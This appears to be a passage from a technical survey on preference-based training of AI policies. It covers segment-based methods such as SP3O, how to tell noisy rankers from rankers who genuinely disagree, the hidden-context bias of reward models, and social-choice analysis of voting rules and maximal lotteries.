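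ZPG is a *zeroth-order* method, meaning it tests whether a change to the parameters helped without calculating how each parameter affects the policy's actions. It works in environments with random events, where DPO's derivation fails, but testing one random direction reveals little about a network with thousands of parameters. In Zhang and Ying's error bound, doubling the number of parameters requires about 16 times as many rankers per pair to keep the error from the votes constant.

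The second idea comes from *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Its algorithm, P3O, samples two answers to a prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward. Scores of 5 and 3 therefore lead to the same update as scores of 105 and 103. PPO lacks this property, so two reward models that contain the same preferences can produce different policies. The original P3O gets the difference from a trained reward model and treats a whole answer as one action.

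### How SP3O uses segments

Assmus and colleagues extend P3O to tasks with many steps and replace the reward model with votes. SP3O works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and cut its trajectories into segments of L steps.
2. Pair the segments at random and ask M rankers to vote on each pair.
3. Convert each vote share into a difference D.
4. Update the policy several times on these pairs, then collect new trajectories.

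SP3O assumes that a ranker judges a segment by the discounted rewards of its first L − 1 steps, plus a forecast of the reward that the current policy will earn from the last step onwards. A segment in which a robot moves towards a goal can therefore win even if neither segment reaches the goal. CPL also handles this case, but it assumes that the ranker knows how well the best possible policy would do, while SP3O only requires the ranker to predict how well the current policy will do.

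Segments may start in different states, so a robot that was already running fast can win even if its actions in the segment were no better. Because the rival segment is random, this advantage averages out over many pairs, though it adds noise. Assmus and colleagues prove that the gradient from segments points in the same direction as the gradient for the full task, provided that the ranker's forecasts are correct and the policy hasn't changed since it produced the segments.

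The first update changes the policy, so SP3O then applies importance weights, each the product of one probability ratio per step. These weights become extreme over long trajectories, which gives short segments a large practical advantage. If every action in a 20-step segment becomes 1% more likely, the weight is only 1.22.

SP3O also *clips* the ratios, limiting each to between 0.8 and 1.2 in part of its loss. Once an action in a winning segment has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further generally brings no more gain in that round.

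SP3O uses one difference D for the whole segment and never estimates how good each step was. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that methods which learn from preferences between segments but train the policy on estimates for single steps become much worse at identifying which actions caused a result. Their method also updates the policy on whole segments, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

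### Choosing the segment length

For a fixed number N of steps shown to the rankers, Assmus and colleagues bound the error in the policy's estimated value by

( 1 / (1 − γ) ) √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) ν

Here ν is the largest error in the ranker's forecast, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each is longer. The second term shrinks as L increases because the forecast covers a more distant, more heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first term by 3.2 and reduces the second from 96% to 61% of ν.

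Showing more steps reduces only the first term, so a larger budget favours longer segments. Assmus and colleagues tested segments of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and found that the best length rose steadily with the budget.

*LEMUR* (2026), which trains reward models on comparisons from several rankers, reports a similar test. Performance held up when segments shrank from 50 steps to 35 and even to 1, though longer segments did somewhat better. The number of comparisons stayed at 300 per ranker whatever the segment length, so longer segments had an advantage that they don't have in SP3O's bound.

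### Results for SP3O

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO, P3O and ZPG on three simulated robots, varying the episode length. They trained every policy for 100 updates and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Robot | Reward per step improved in longer episodes | Stayed about the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SP3O, online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
| HalfCheetah | none | SP3O, P3O | online DPO, ZPG |
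| Swimmer | SP3O | none | online DPO, P3O, ZPG |

In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three rivals on every robot with at least one of its segment lengths (5, 20 and 50 steps), though having three settings gave it some advantage.

Assmus and colleagues matched the methods by the total number of steps rankers saw, so SP3O's rankers gave many more verdicts than those for online DPO and P3O. For 1,000-step episodes, online DPO and P3O used 45 pairs per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments used 2,250. A program cast 50 votes on every pair, so SP3O received about 11 million votes during training and the other two received 225,000 each. The matching is fair if watching takes most of a ranker's time, but not if each decision takes additional time or effort.

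The simulated rankers were also unusually well informed. Their forecast for a segment was the reward the robot went on to earn, which a person watching 20 steps would have to guess. The experiment therefore shows how SP3O performs with excellent feedback. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs a great deal of feedback throughout training.

They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. SP3O compared single sentences, while online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations. A toxicity classifier ranked the outputs, and SP3O and P3O set D to +1 or −1 according to its choice, so this test didn't use vote shares.

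SP3O's output was less toxic than online DPO's and about as toxic as P3O's at the same distance from the original model. As the continuations grew from 64 tokens to 128 and 256, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two more slowly. The balance between toxicity and distance stayed similar for all three, so the benefit was mainly speed. Toxicity suits this method because it usually shows in a single sentence, whereas a mistake in a long argument may not.

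### What the votes leave out

Cyclic votes break SP3O's assumption that a true reward lies behind every vote. In the gait example, each two-to-one vote corresponds to a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69. The votes on a against b and on b against c imply that a is better than c by 1.39, but in the direct vote c is ahead by 0.69. SP3O can still update the policy on these votes because it doesn't have to fit them to one scale, but its guarantees no longer apply.

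Inverting the share also treats agreement among rankers as strength of preference. If ten rankers all slightly prefer one segment, the 10–0 vote gives the largest possible difference. If eight slightly prefer it and the other two would be seriously harmed by it, the difference is still 1.39 in its favour.

Zhang and Ying describe the usual justification, in which everyone shares one utility and individual votes vary because of private noise. A 5–5 vote then means the two segments are equally good, and D is zero. SP3O gets the same zero whether ten indifferent rankers chose at random or five strongly preferred one segment and five strongly preferred the other.

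## Telling noisy rankers from rankers who disagree

SP3O can't tell a group of undecided rankers from an evenly divided one. Every method that pools its comparisons has this problem, because pooling records which output won but not who chose it.

Suppose half the rankers put three answers in the order a, b, c and the other half put them in the order c, b, a. The two halves disagree on every pair, so the votes on each pair split 50–50. Rankers who choose at random also split 50–50 on every pair. In both cases, given enough votes, a reward model fits equal scores, DPO and IPO leave the reference policy unchanged, and every policy is a minimax winner.

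But in the divided population, the answer b is a compromise because it is everyone's second choice. A policy that always produces b gives nobody there their least preferred answer, while one that always produces a gives half the rankers theirs. Among coin-tossers, b has no such advantage. A developer who sees only the pooled votes can't tell whether there is a conflict to settle.

### What a vote share leaves open

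Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a pooled vote leaves open. They describe each pair of answers by three quantities:

- μ is the preference margin.
- τ is *persistent disagreement*, the variance of the margin from one ranker to another. Someone who always picks the same answer has a personal margin of 1 or −1, and a coin-tosser has a margin of 0.
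- α is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the form had allowed it.

Pooled forced-choice votes determine only μ. Any values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fit the votes equally well. For example, a 60/40 split has μ = 0.2. If α = 0, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. At τ = 0, every ranker is unsure and picks the first answer 60% of the time. At τ = 0.96, 60% of rankers always pick the first answer and 40% always pick the second. The split could also come from 80% of responses being guesses and the other 20% all favouring the first answer. More votes don't help, because all these populations produce the same split.

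Asking the same ranker the same question twice separates noise from disagreement. If every ranker is unsure and picks the first option 60% of the time, one ranker's two answers differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), as often as the answers of two different rankers. If the rankers are instead split 60/40 into two firm camps, nobody changes their answer, but two different rankers still disagree 48% of the time. In general, the rate of disagreement between two rankers exceeds the rate at which one ranker changes their answer by τ/2. Letting rankers abstain reveals α.

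The formula assumes that a ranker's two answers are independent given the ranker's stable views. If a ranker remembered the first answer and repeated it, noise would be mistaken for a stable view. A high τ also doesn't prove that rankers have different values, because a ranker who consistently misreads the instructions can raise it too. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement should be preserved.

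They tested the theory only on simulated data that matched its assumptions, with 512 ordinary votes per pair and between 2 and 64 extra labels of each kind. The task was to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answers or ask for more information. Rules based on pooled votes alone did little better than chance, while rules that also used repeated questions and abstentions chose reliably. Preference datasets for language models usually have only a few labels per pair, so it would be difficult to estimate τ for each pair separately.

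### What a single reward learns

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a ranker's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the ranker is, which instructions they received and random errors of judgement. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model orders the options by *Borda score*, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to the other options.

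The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score, with a penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, apart from the effect of the penalty. Since the predicted rate rises with the option's score, ranking the options by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The earlier gait example, in which a came out ahead because it met b more often, violates the assumption that pairs are chosen uniformly.

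Suppose 60% of rankers order three answers a, b, c and 40% order them b, c, a.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model puts b first and predicts that 58% of rankers prefer it to a, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda voting, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head. SPO's minimax winner would always produce a. There is a case for ranking b first, since nobody puts it last and 40% of rankers put a last. But that ranking depends on the dataset including c, which nobody puts first. Without c, a would win 60/40.

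Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that rankers may gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 60% camp could pretend to rank b last. The Borda scores would become 60% for a, 50% for c and 40% for b, so the camp's favourite, a, would win.

A Borda score counts how many options a ranker places below an answer, regardless of how much better the answer is. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 10. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning it brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score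 that answer higher.

No method can always recover how options rank by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. A Bradley–Terry fit can recover this ranking when the hidden context is only independent noise with the same distribution for every option, except for some unusual distributions. Pooling is therefore reasonable when rankers differ only by this kind of noise.

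DPO has the same limits because it fits its implicit reward with the same loss. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method that, like DPO, minimises an average loss over anonymous pairs can reliably estimate how much the reward difference between two answers varies from user to user.

### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that x beats y is

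P(x, y) = Φ( (m(x) − m(y)) / √( s(x)² + s(y)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides people wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, so the best fit gives it a large s. A mediocre answer that everyone judges alike loses to good rivals and beats bad ones, so its s is small.

They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which half the labels show which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. The model was given no information about which question a labeller had answered. It estimated that the answers themselves, as opposed to hidden context, accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two combined.

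The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13.4% of the time. This pessimistic scoring was essential, because the same distributional model rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when it scored answers by their averages. With pessimistic scoring, it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

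The method can show that something is missing from the data, but not what. Errors of judgement widen an answer's range just as opposing values do. In the example with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, the pooled data are identical to those from rankers who toss coins, so the method can't distinguish the two populations.

### Collecting more than pooled pairs

The easiest improvement is to record who made each choice. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) lists five prominent datasets that lack this information, including Helpful and Harmless and WebGPT. Pick-a-Pic, which has over 500,000 comparisons of generated images, does identify its users. AI-EDI-Space does too, and its 22 participants each made at least 500 comparisons of street views in Montreal, for a total of 19,990.

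If we know which ranker gave each answer, two different questions per ranker are enough to reveal the camps in the a, b, c example. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, whereas if rankers answered at random, only half of those who chose a over b would also choose b over c. Recovering each person's full preferences takes far more questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the number of varied comparisons per person has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward, which is impractical for a model with many parameters.

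They propose asking each person to choose the best of three answers instead. In the divided population, a and c each get half of the votes and b gets none, while coin-tossers give each answer a third. One vote per person is then enough to tell the two populations apart, without recording who cast each vote.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from econometrics to show that, with unlimited rankers, choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of preferences, but one choice between two options per ranker does not. The proof assumes that each ranker's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer and that extreme weights are rare. The features must also vary enough, and the answers a ranker sees must not depend on that ranker's preferences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model with normally distributed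 rewards, where best-of-three choices are sufficient and necessary.

Asking rankers to choose among three options still can't replace asking each ranker repeatedly. If every ranker switched at random between the orders a, b, c and c, b, a, one choice from each would look the same as if there were two groups of rankers, each always using one of those orders. The econometric proof rules out this switching by assuming a particular form of noise.

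### One policy for each type of ranker

Chidambaram and colleagues use these data in EM-DPO, which combines DPO with *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way to find groups when nobody has labelled them. The developer picks the number of types, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. For each ranker, estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's share of the population times the probability that its policy gives to all of the ranker's choices.
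2. Update the population shares, then train each type's policy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose two types of ranker are equally common, and a ranker has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second's gives each 0.4, the three choices together have a probability of 0.512 under the first policy and 0.064 under the second. The ranker therefore has an 89% probability of belonging to the first type, so these choices count with a weight of 0.89 for the first policy and 0.11 for the second.

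One experiment used simulated rankers with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each ranker chose once, from either two phrases or three. The table shows how often the best available policy for each personality ordered new phrases correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
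| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three improved the policies for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but these policies remained far less accurate than those trained with the types known. The policies trained with known types also had more training data, so imperfect grouping may not explain the whole gap. Some of the improvement could come from the extra information in a choice among three compared with a choice between two.

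In another experiment, simulated rankers answered 32 poll questions each, following the distribution of opinion in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

EM-DPO assumes that people fall into a few distinct types, though preferences probably vary continuously. Its result can also depend on the starting point. It produces several policies, so if users can't each have their own, someone still has to decide how to combine them.

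### Reward experts and smoothing

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mixture inside the reward model. The model has four *experts*, parts of the network that each score a trajectory, and a *router* that assigns each expert a weight. The final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. With only two experts, for example, scores of 6 and 2 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give a final score of 5.

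The router's weights depend only on the trajectory, not on the ranker, so each trajectory still has one score. PrefMoE therefore cannot represent two people who order the same pair differently. For the camps that rank the answers a, b, c and c, b, a, its best fit would give all three answers equal scores, as would any other reward model's.

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on comparisons from 100 crowdworkers. On six simulated walking and running tasks, PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same model with a single expert. With the total number of comparisons held constant, the two performed about equally when only 10 people supplied them, and PrefMoE's lead grew as the number of people increased. Yuan and colleagues suggest that on one task, one expert had specialised in stability and another in forward progress.

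PrefMoE's advantage over the single-expert model also grew when an extra 30% of the labels were flipped at random, with PrefMoE keeping 88% of its original score and the single-expert model keeping 74%. Random flips contain no groups to discover, so the advantage doesn't show that the experts found groups of rankers. The benchmark measured success by each task's true reward, which tests how well a method recovers one standard from inconsistent labels, not how well it serves 100 people.

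Xue and colleagues explicitly treat diversity among annotators as noise. Their simulated annotators all share one true reward and differ only in the errors they make, such as short-sightedness or failing to distinguish similar clips. The method averages several reward models, giving more weight to those that appear more confident about a step. Smoothing out the annotators' differences this way makes sense in the simulation because every departure from the true reward is an error. With real people, it could also smooth away a minority's preferences.

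These methods differ in whether they need a separate reward model.

| Method | Information about rankers | Result | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Two answers from the same person | Persistent disagreement on each pair | No |
| EM-DPO | Each ranker's choices | One policy per type | No |
| Distributional preference learning | None | A range of scores per answer | Yes |
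| PrefMoE | None | One score per trajectory | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues' method | None | One score per step | Yes, several |

Like DPO, EM-DPO still has an implicit reward.

### How much people disagree

In *TaP* (2025), human annotators comparing two answers agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300. If everyone had the same preferences, an error rate of about 11% per person would produce this figure. A population that never made errors but split 89 to 11 on every pair would also produce it, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

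*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 in one and 0.39 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the dataset with higher agreement, annotators preferred different answers in 24% of examples, not counting cases where all of them reported ties or only slight preferences.

Some evidence suggests that error accounts for a large share of the disagreement between rankers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled pairs without AI assistance matched the original human label 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on potentially controversial ones. If the 19% mismatch on objective questions is mostly error, controversy added only about five percentage points to the mismatch.

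Other evidence points to lasting differences between groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as disagreement. The responses also came from a model without safety training and dealt with gender, a topic likely to divide people.

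Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Conservatives also rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The study's statistical model included country, but the significant effects it reports are for gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

However, a person's demographic group is a poor predictor of their individual ratings. Within each gender, political or ethnic group that the researchers compared, agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a separate policy for each demographic group would therefore still combine rankings from people who disagree.

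Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing each response's ratings with a majority vote. Majority voting leaves one rating per response instead of about three, so the additional training data may explain part of this gain.

Using language models as rankers would hide much of this variation. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than the human annotators did. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that people's preferences varied significantly more than those of 21 leading language models.

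## Combining conflicting rankings into one policy

Even when rankers disagree, a developer has to train one policy. Every training method turns the rankers' comparisons into probabilities for the possible answers, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to. *Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of voting, offers ways to compare these rules.

Suppose again that 60% of rankers prefer A and 40% prefer B. The minimax winner always produces A. Starting from a uniform reference policy at β = 0.1, DPO produces A 98.3% of the time and IPO 73.1%. A *proportional* rule produces each answer with probability equal to the share of rankers who put it first, so it produces A 60% of the time.

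### What a bare majority gets

Swamy and colleagues argue for the minimax winner partly on grounds of fairness, but their claim that it never makes "a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy" is false whenever a bare majority agrees. If 51% of rankers prefer A to B, the minimax winner always produces A, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. The claim does hold for their own example, a three-way cycle in which the minimax winner uses each option a third of the time.

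The minimax winner's guarantee is an average over all rankers, which puts no limit on how often any particular group loses.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that A's share also jumps from 0 to 100% as its support passes one half. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 100 randomly chosen people vote, B gets more votes about 38% of the time, and the policy then always produces B, the less popular answer.

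In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020) question the assumption that a random mixture of policies has a win rate equal to the average of its parts' win rates. They describe two driving policies, A designed for comfort and B for speed. Of the people asked, 60% prefer A, so A is the minimax winner. Yet when a third policy picks A or B at random with equal probability, a majority prefers it to A alone and to B alone. The minimax calculation rules this out because it relies on the averaging assumption.

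Their explanation is that A does badly on speed and B on comfort, while the mixture is acceptable on both. They therefore collect separate comparisons for each criterion and look for the policy that comes closest to a chosen target, such as satisfying 40% of people on both comfort and speed. In their user study, people preferred the resulting policies overall to the minimax winner. This objection applies when people judge a mixture as a whole, as a passenger might after many trips, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question sees only one of the answers.

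### Three groups

With three answers, the rules can disagree about which one should come first. Suppose the rankers form three groups:

| Share of rankers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 65% to 35%. B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%, so the votes form a cycle.

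*Plurality* voting, which counts only first choices, picks A with 40%.

A reward model scores B highest. If every pair appears equally often in the data, its scores follow the Borda order, as explained earlier. Each answer's vote shares against the other two add up to 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 for A, 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 for B and 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20, respectively. They imply that 52% of rankers prefer B to A, but only 35% do.

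The minimax winner mixes all three answers. The preference margins are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against C, for example, it gains 0.20 × 0.50 when it produces B and loses 0.50 × 0.20 when it produces A, so it breaks even.

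C, the smallest group's favourite, therefore appears more often than B, the second-largest group's favourite. B beats C so heavily that a small probability of B is enough to stop C from winning. For three groups with these rankings, none of them a majority, the probability of B is one minus twice the size of the group that favours A. The formula doesn't include the size of B's own group, so if five percentage points of the population moved from C's group to B's, B would stay at 20%, C would fall to 20% and A would rise to 60%.

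The table adds DPO and IPO, both with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. IPO's comparison distribution μ is also uniform.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model without a penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DPO | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| IPO | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Minimax winner | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | 40% | 35% | 25% |

### Borda and Copeland scores

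Swamy and colleagues say that training a reward model is like choosing the *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the most rivals. But their formula adds up an option's margins over all its rivals. The two criteria agree when every margin is 1, 0 or −1, as in their example, because the sum is then the number of wins minus the number of losses.

With graded preferences, the sum of margins gives the Borda order instead. For the three groups, the sums are 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.30 for C, so B comes first. Each is twice the option's Borda sum, minus the number of rivals. By Copeland's count all three options tie, since each beats one rival. The difference matters because an option that beats every rival always has the highest Copeland score but, as the previous section showed, may not have the highest Borda score.

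### What to ask of a voting rule

Social choice theorists judge rules by *axioms*, properties that a good rule should have. Six are relevant here:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every ranker prefers x to y, the rule shouldn't favour y over x.
- *Majority consistency*: the rule should always choose an answer that more than half of rankers put first. The stronger *Condorcet consistency* requires it to choose any answer that beats each rival in a head-to-head vote.
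- *Consistency under merging*: if two populations would separately choose the same policy, they should also choose it together. Otherwise, a developer could change the result by splitting up the rankers.
- *Proportionality*: each answer's probability should match the share of rankers who put it first.
- *Resistance to clones*: adding a near-copy of one answer shouldn't change the probabilities of the others. Two answers are clones if no ranker places another answer between them.
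- *Resistance to misreporting*: a ranker shouldn't gain by giving a false ranking.

No rule can meet all six requirements. If 60% of rankers prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, majority consistency requires the policy never to choose B, while proportionality requires it to choose B 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that Condorcet consistency conflicts even with a much weaker form of proportionality, under which every group's favourite must get at least a fixed fraction of its proportional share.

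The table compares four rules. *Random dictatorship* picks one ranker at random and produces that ranker's favourite answer, so it is exactly proportional. The last column shows Kim and colleagues' rule, which estimates proportional shares from pairwise votes.

| Axiom | Reward model (Borda) | Minimax winner | Random dictatorship | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If scores are unrestricted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
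| Majority consistency | No | Yes | No | No |
| Merging | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | No | No | Yes | Approximately |
| Clones | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misreporting | No | No | Yes | Limited protection |

These conclusions assume exact vote shares and no penalty for deviating from the reference policy. With a penalty, even Pareto optimality can fail. If every ranker prefers A to B but the reference policy produces A only 10% of the time, IPO at β = 1 raises A to just 15%.

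In the previous section's example of hidden context, one camp ranked the answers a, b, c and the other ranked them b, c, a. The answers b and c are clones, which is why adding c could put b ahead of a, the majority's favourite, in the Borda order. Anyone who can add candidate answers to the dataset can promote an answer they prefer in the same way.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

A reward model that can give each answer any score satisfies Pareto optimality. Practical reward models are more restricted because they must calculate scores from an answer's features to rate answers that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one answer above another even when every ranker prefers the second.

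Their proof uses six answers, which here have specific numbers for their two features:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of rankers order the six options a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and 40% order them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Each ranking fits a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 4 for the first and −1 and 0 for the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c.

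The best Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes has weights of about 0.27 and 0.01. It gives c a reward of 0 and c′ a reward of about −0.003, so it ranks c above c′ even though every ranker prefers c′. The larger feature differences among a, b and c determine the weights, because c and c′ have such similar features that reversing their order barely changes the total loss.

The fit also violates majority consistency for rankings, because the fitted order differs from the complete order that a majority of rankers share, even though the model could reproduce that order. Ge and colleagues show that other common convex losses have the same two faults, even when every pair appears equally often in the data, which was not the case in the earlier gait example.

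Penalising the model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair fixes the second fault. But a rule that uses only the direction of each majority can't guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting, because it treats a 51% vote and a unanimous vote alike. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights can place there while keeping every unanimous pair in the agreed order, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The rule satisfies both axioms and runs in polynomial time, but it requires knowing which pairs are unanimous.

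These results are purely theoretical and assume fixed features, whereas a large reward model usually learns its features during training. The results show that a reward model can reverse a preference that all the rankers share, but not how often this happens.

### The case for maximal lotteries

Social choice theorists call the minimax winner a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that used only the direction of each majority, and Peter Fishburn proposed the version with margins in 1984. For the three groups, Kreweras's version gives each answer a probability of one third, because it counts all three victories equally.

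The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they are the only rule that satisfies both merging and *composition-consistency*, given some technical assumptions such as continuity. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves this result. Composition-consistency is a stronger form of resistance to clones. It requires a rule to divide probability among clones in the same proportions as it would if they were the only options.

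Merging works because a policy's margin against any rival in the combined population is a weighted average of its margins in the two original populations. If the policy has a margin of at least zero against every rival in both, the same holds in the combined population. Other ways of using the margins lose this property. For example, cubing each margin before solving the game still handles clones correctly but fails the merging axiom. In the three-group example, that rule would give 78% A, 5% B and 17% C.

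Random dictatorship passes the merging axiom and the basic clone test but fails composition-consistency. Suppose 60% of rankers order the options A, B′, B, and 40% order them B, B′, A. Random dictatorship never produces B′, although it would produce B′ 60% of the time if B and B′ were the only options.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the theorem from population shares to a finite number of voters. They also prove that a rule that only selects winners, without adjusting their probabilities, can't satisfy both merging and resistance to clones. The uniqueness result requires an unlimited supply of possible answers. If the supply is finite but has at least five answers, other rules can also qualify.

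Deciding by lottery can seem arbitrary, and Brandl and colleagues accept that it would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They think it suits frequent, low-stakes choices better, such as where co-workers have lunch. They also point out that a maximal lottery randomises only when no option beats every other. A review of 37 studies of elections and similar votes, published between 1955 and 2009, concluded that cycles probably aren't widespread. In simulations with 15 voters, a clear winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50.

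This makes lotteries easier to accept, but it weakens the claim that they protect minorities. Random dictatorship, by contrast, randomises in almost every election, since any option that somebody ranks first has a chance of winning.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue for using maximal lotteries to align language models. They show that Nash learning from human feedback, without its penalty, and related methods such as SPO optimize for maximal lotteries. To test whether training produces the expected results, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. They trained one copy using PPO with a reward model and another using SPO.

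| Population | PPO with a reward model | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prefer blue to red, 2 prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| 3 rank blue, red, green; 2 rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| Three equal groups whose votes form a cycle | Green | About a third each |

Adding green switched the PPO model from blue to red, as the Borda calculation predicts. SPO matched the minimax winner in all three cases. In the cyclic case, the final model ended near equal shares, though SPO's guarantee covers only the average over training. The test used one prompt and three one-word answers, so the right result was known. It confirms the theory in that setting but doesn't show that SPO can find a maximal lottery over open-ended text.

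Maura-Rivero and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to irrelevant alternatives holds for clones and for options that the policy never uses, but adding or removing other options can change the result. In the three-group example, removing C raises A's probability from 50% to 100% and lowers B's from 20% to zero, because A has a 65% majority over B.

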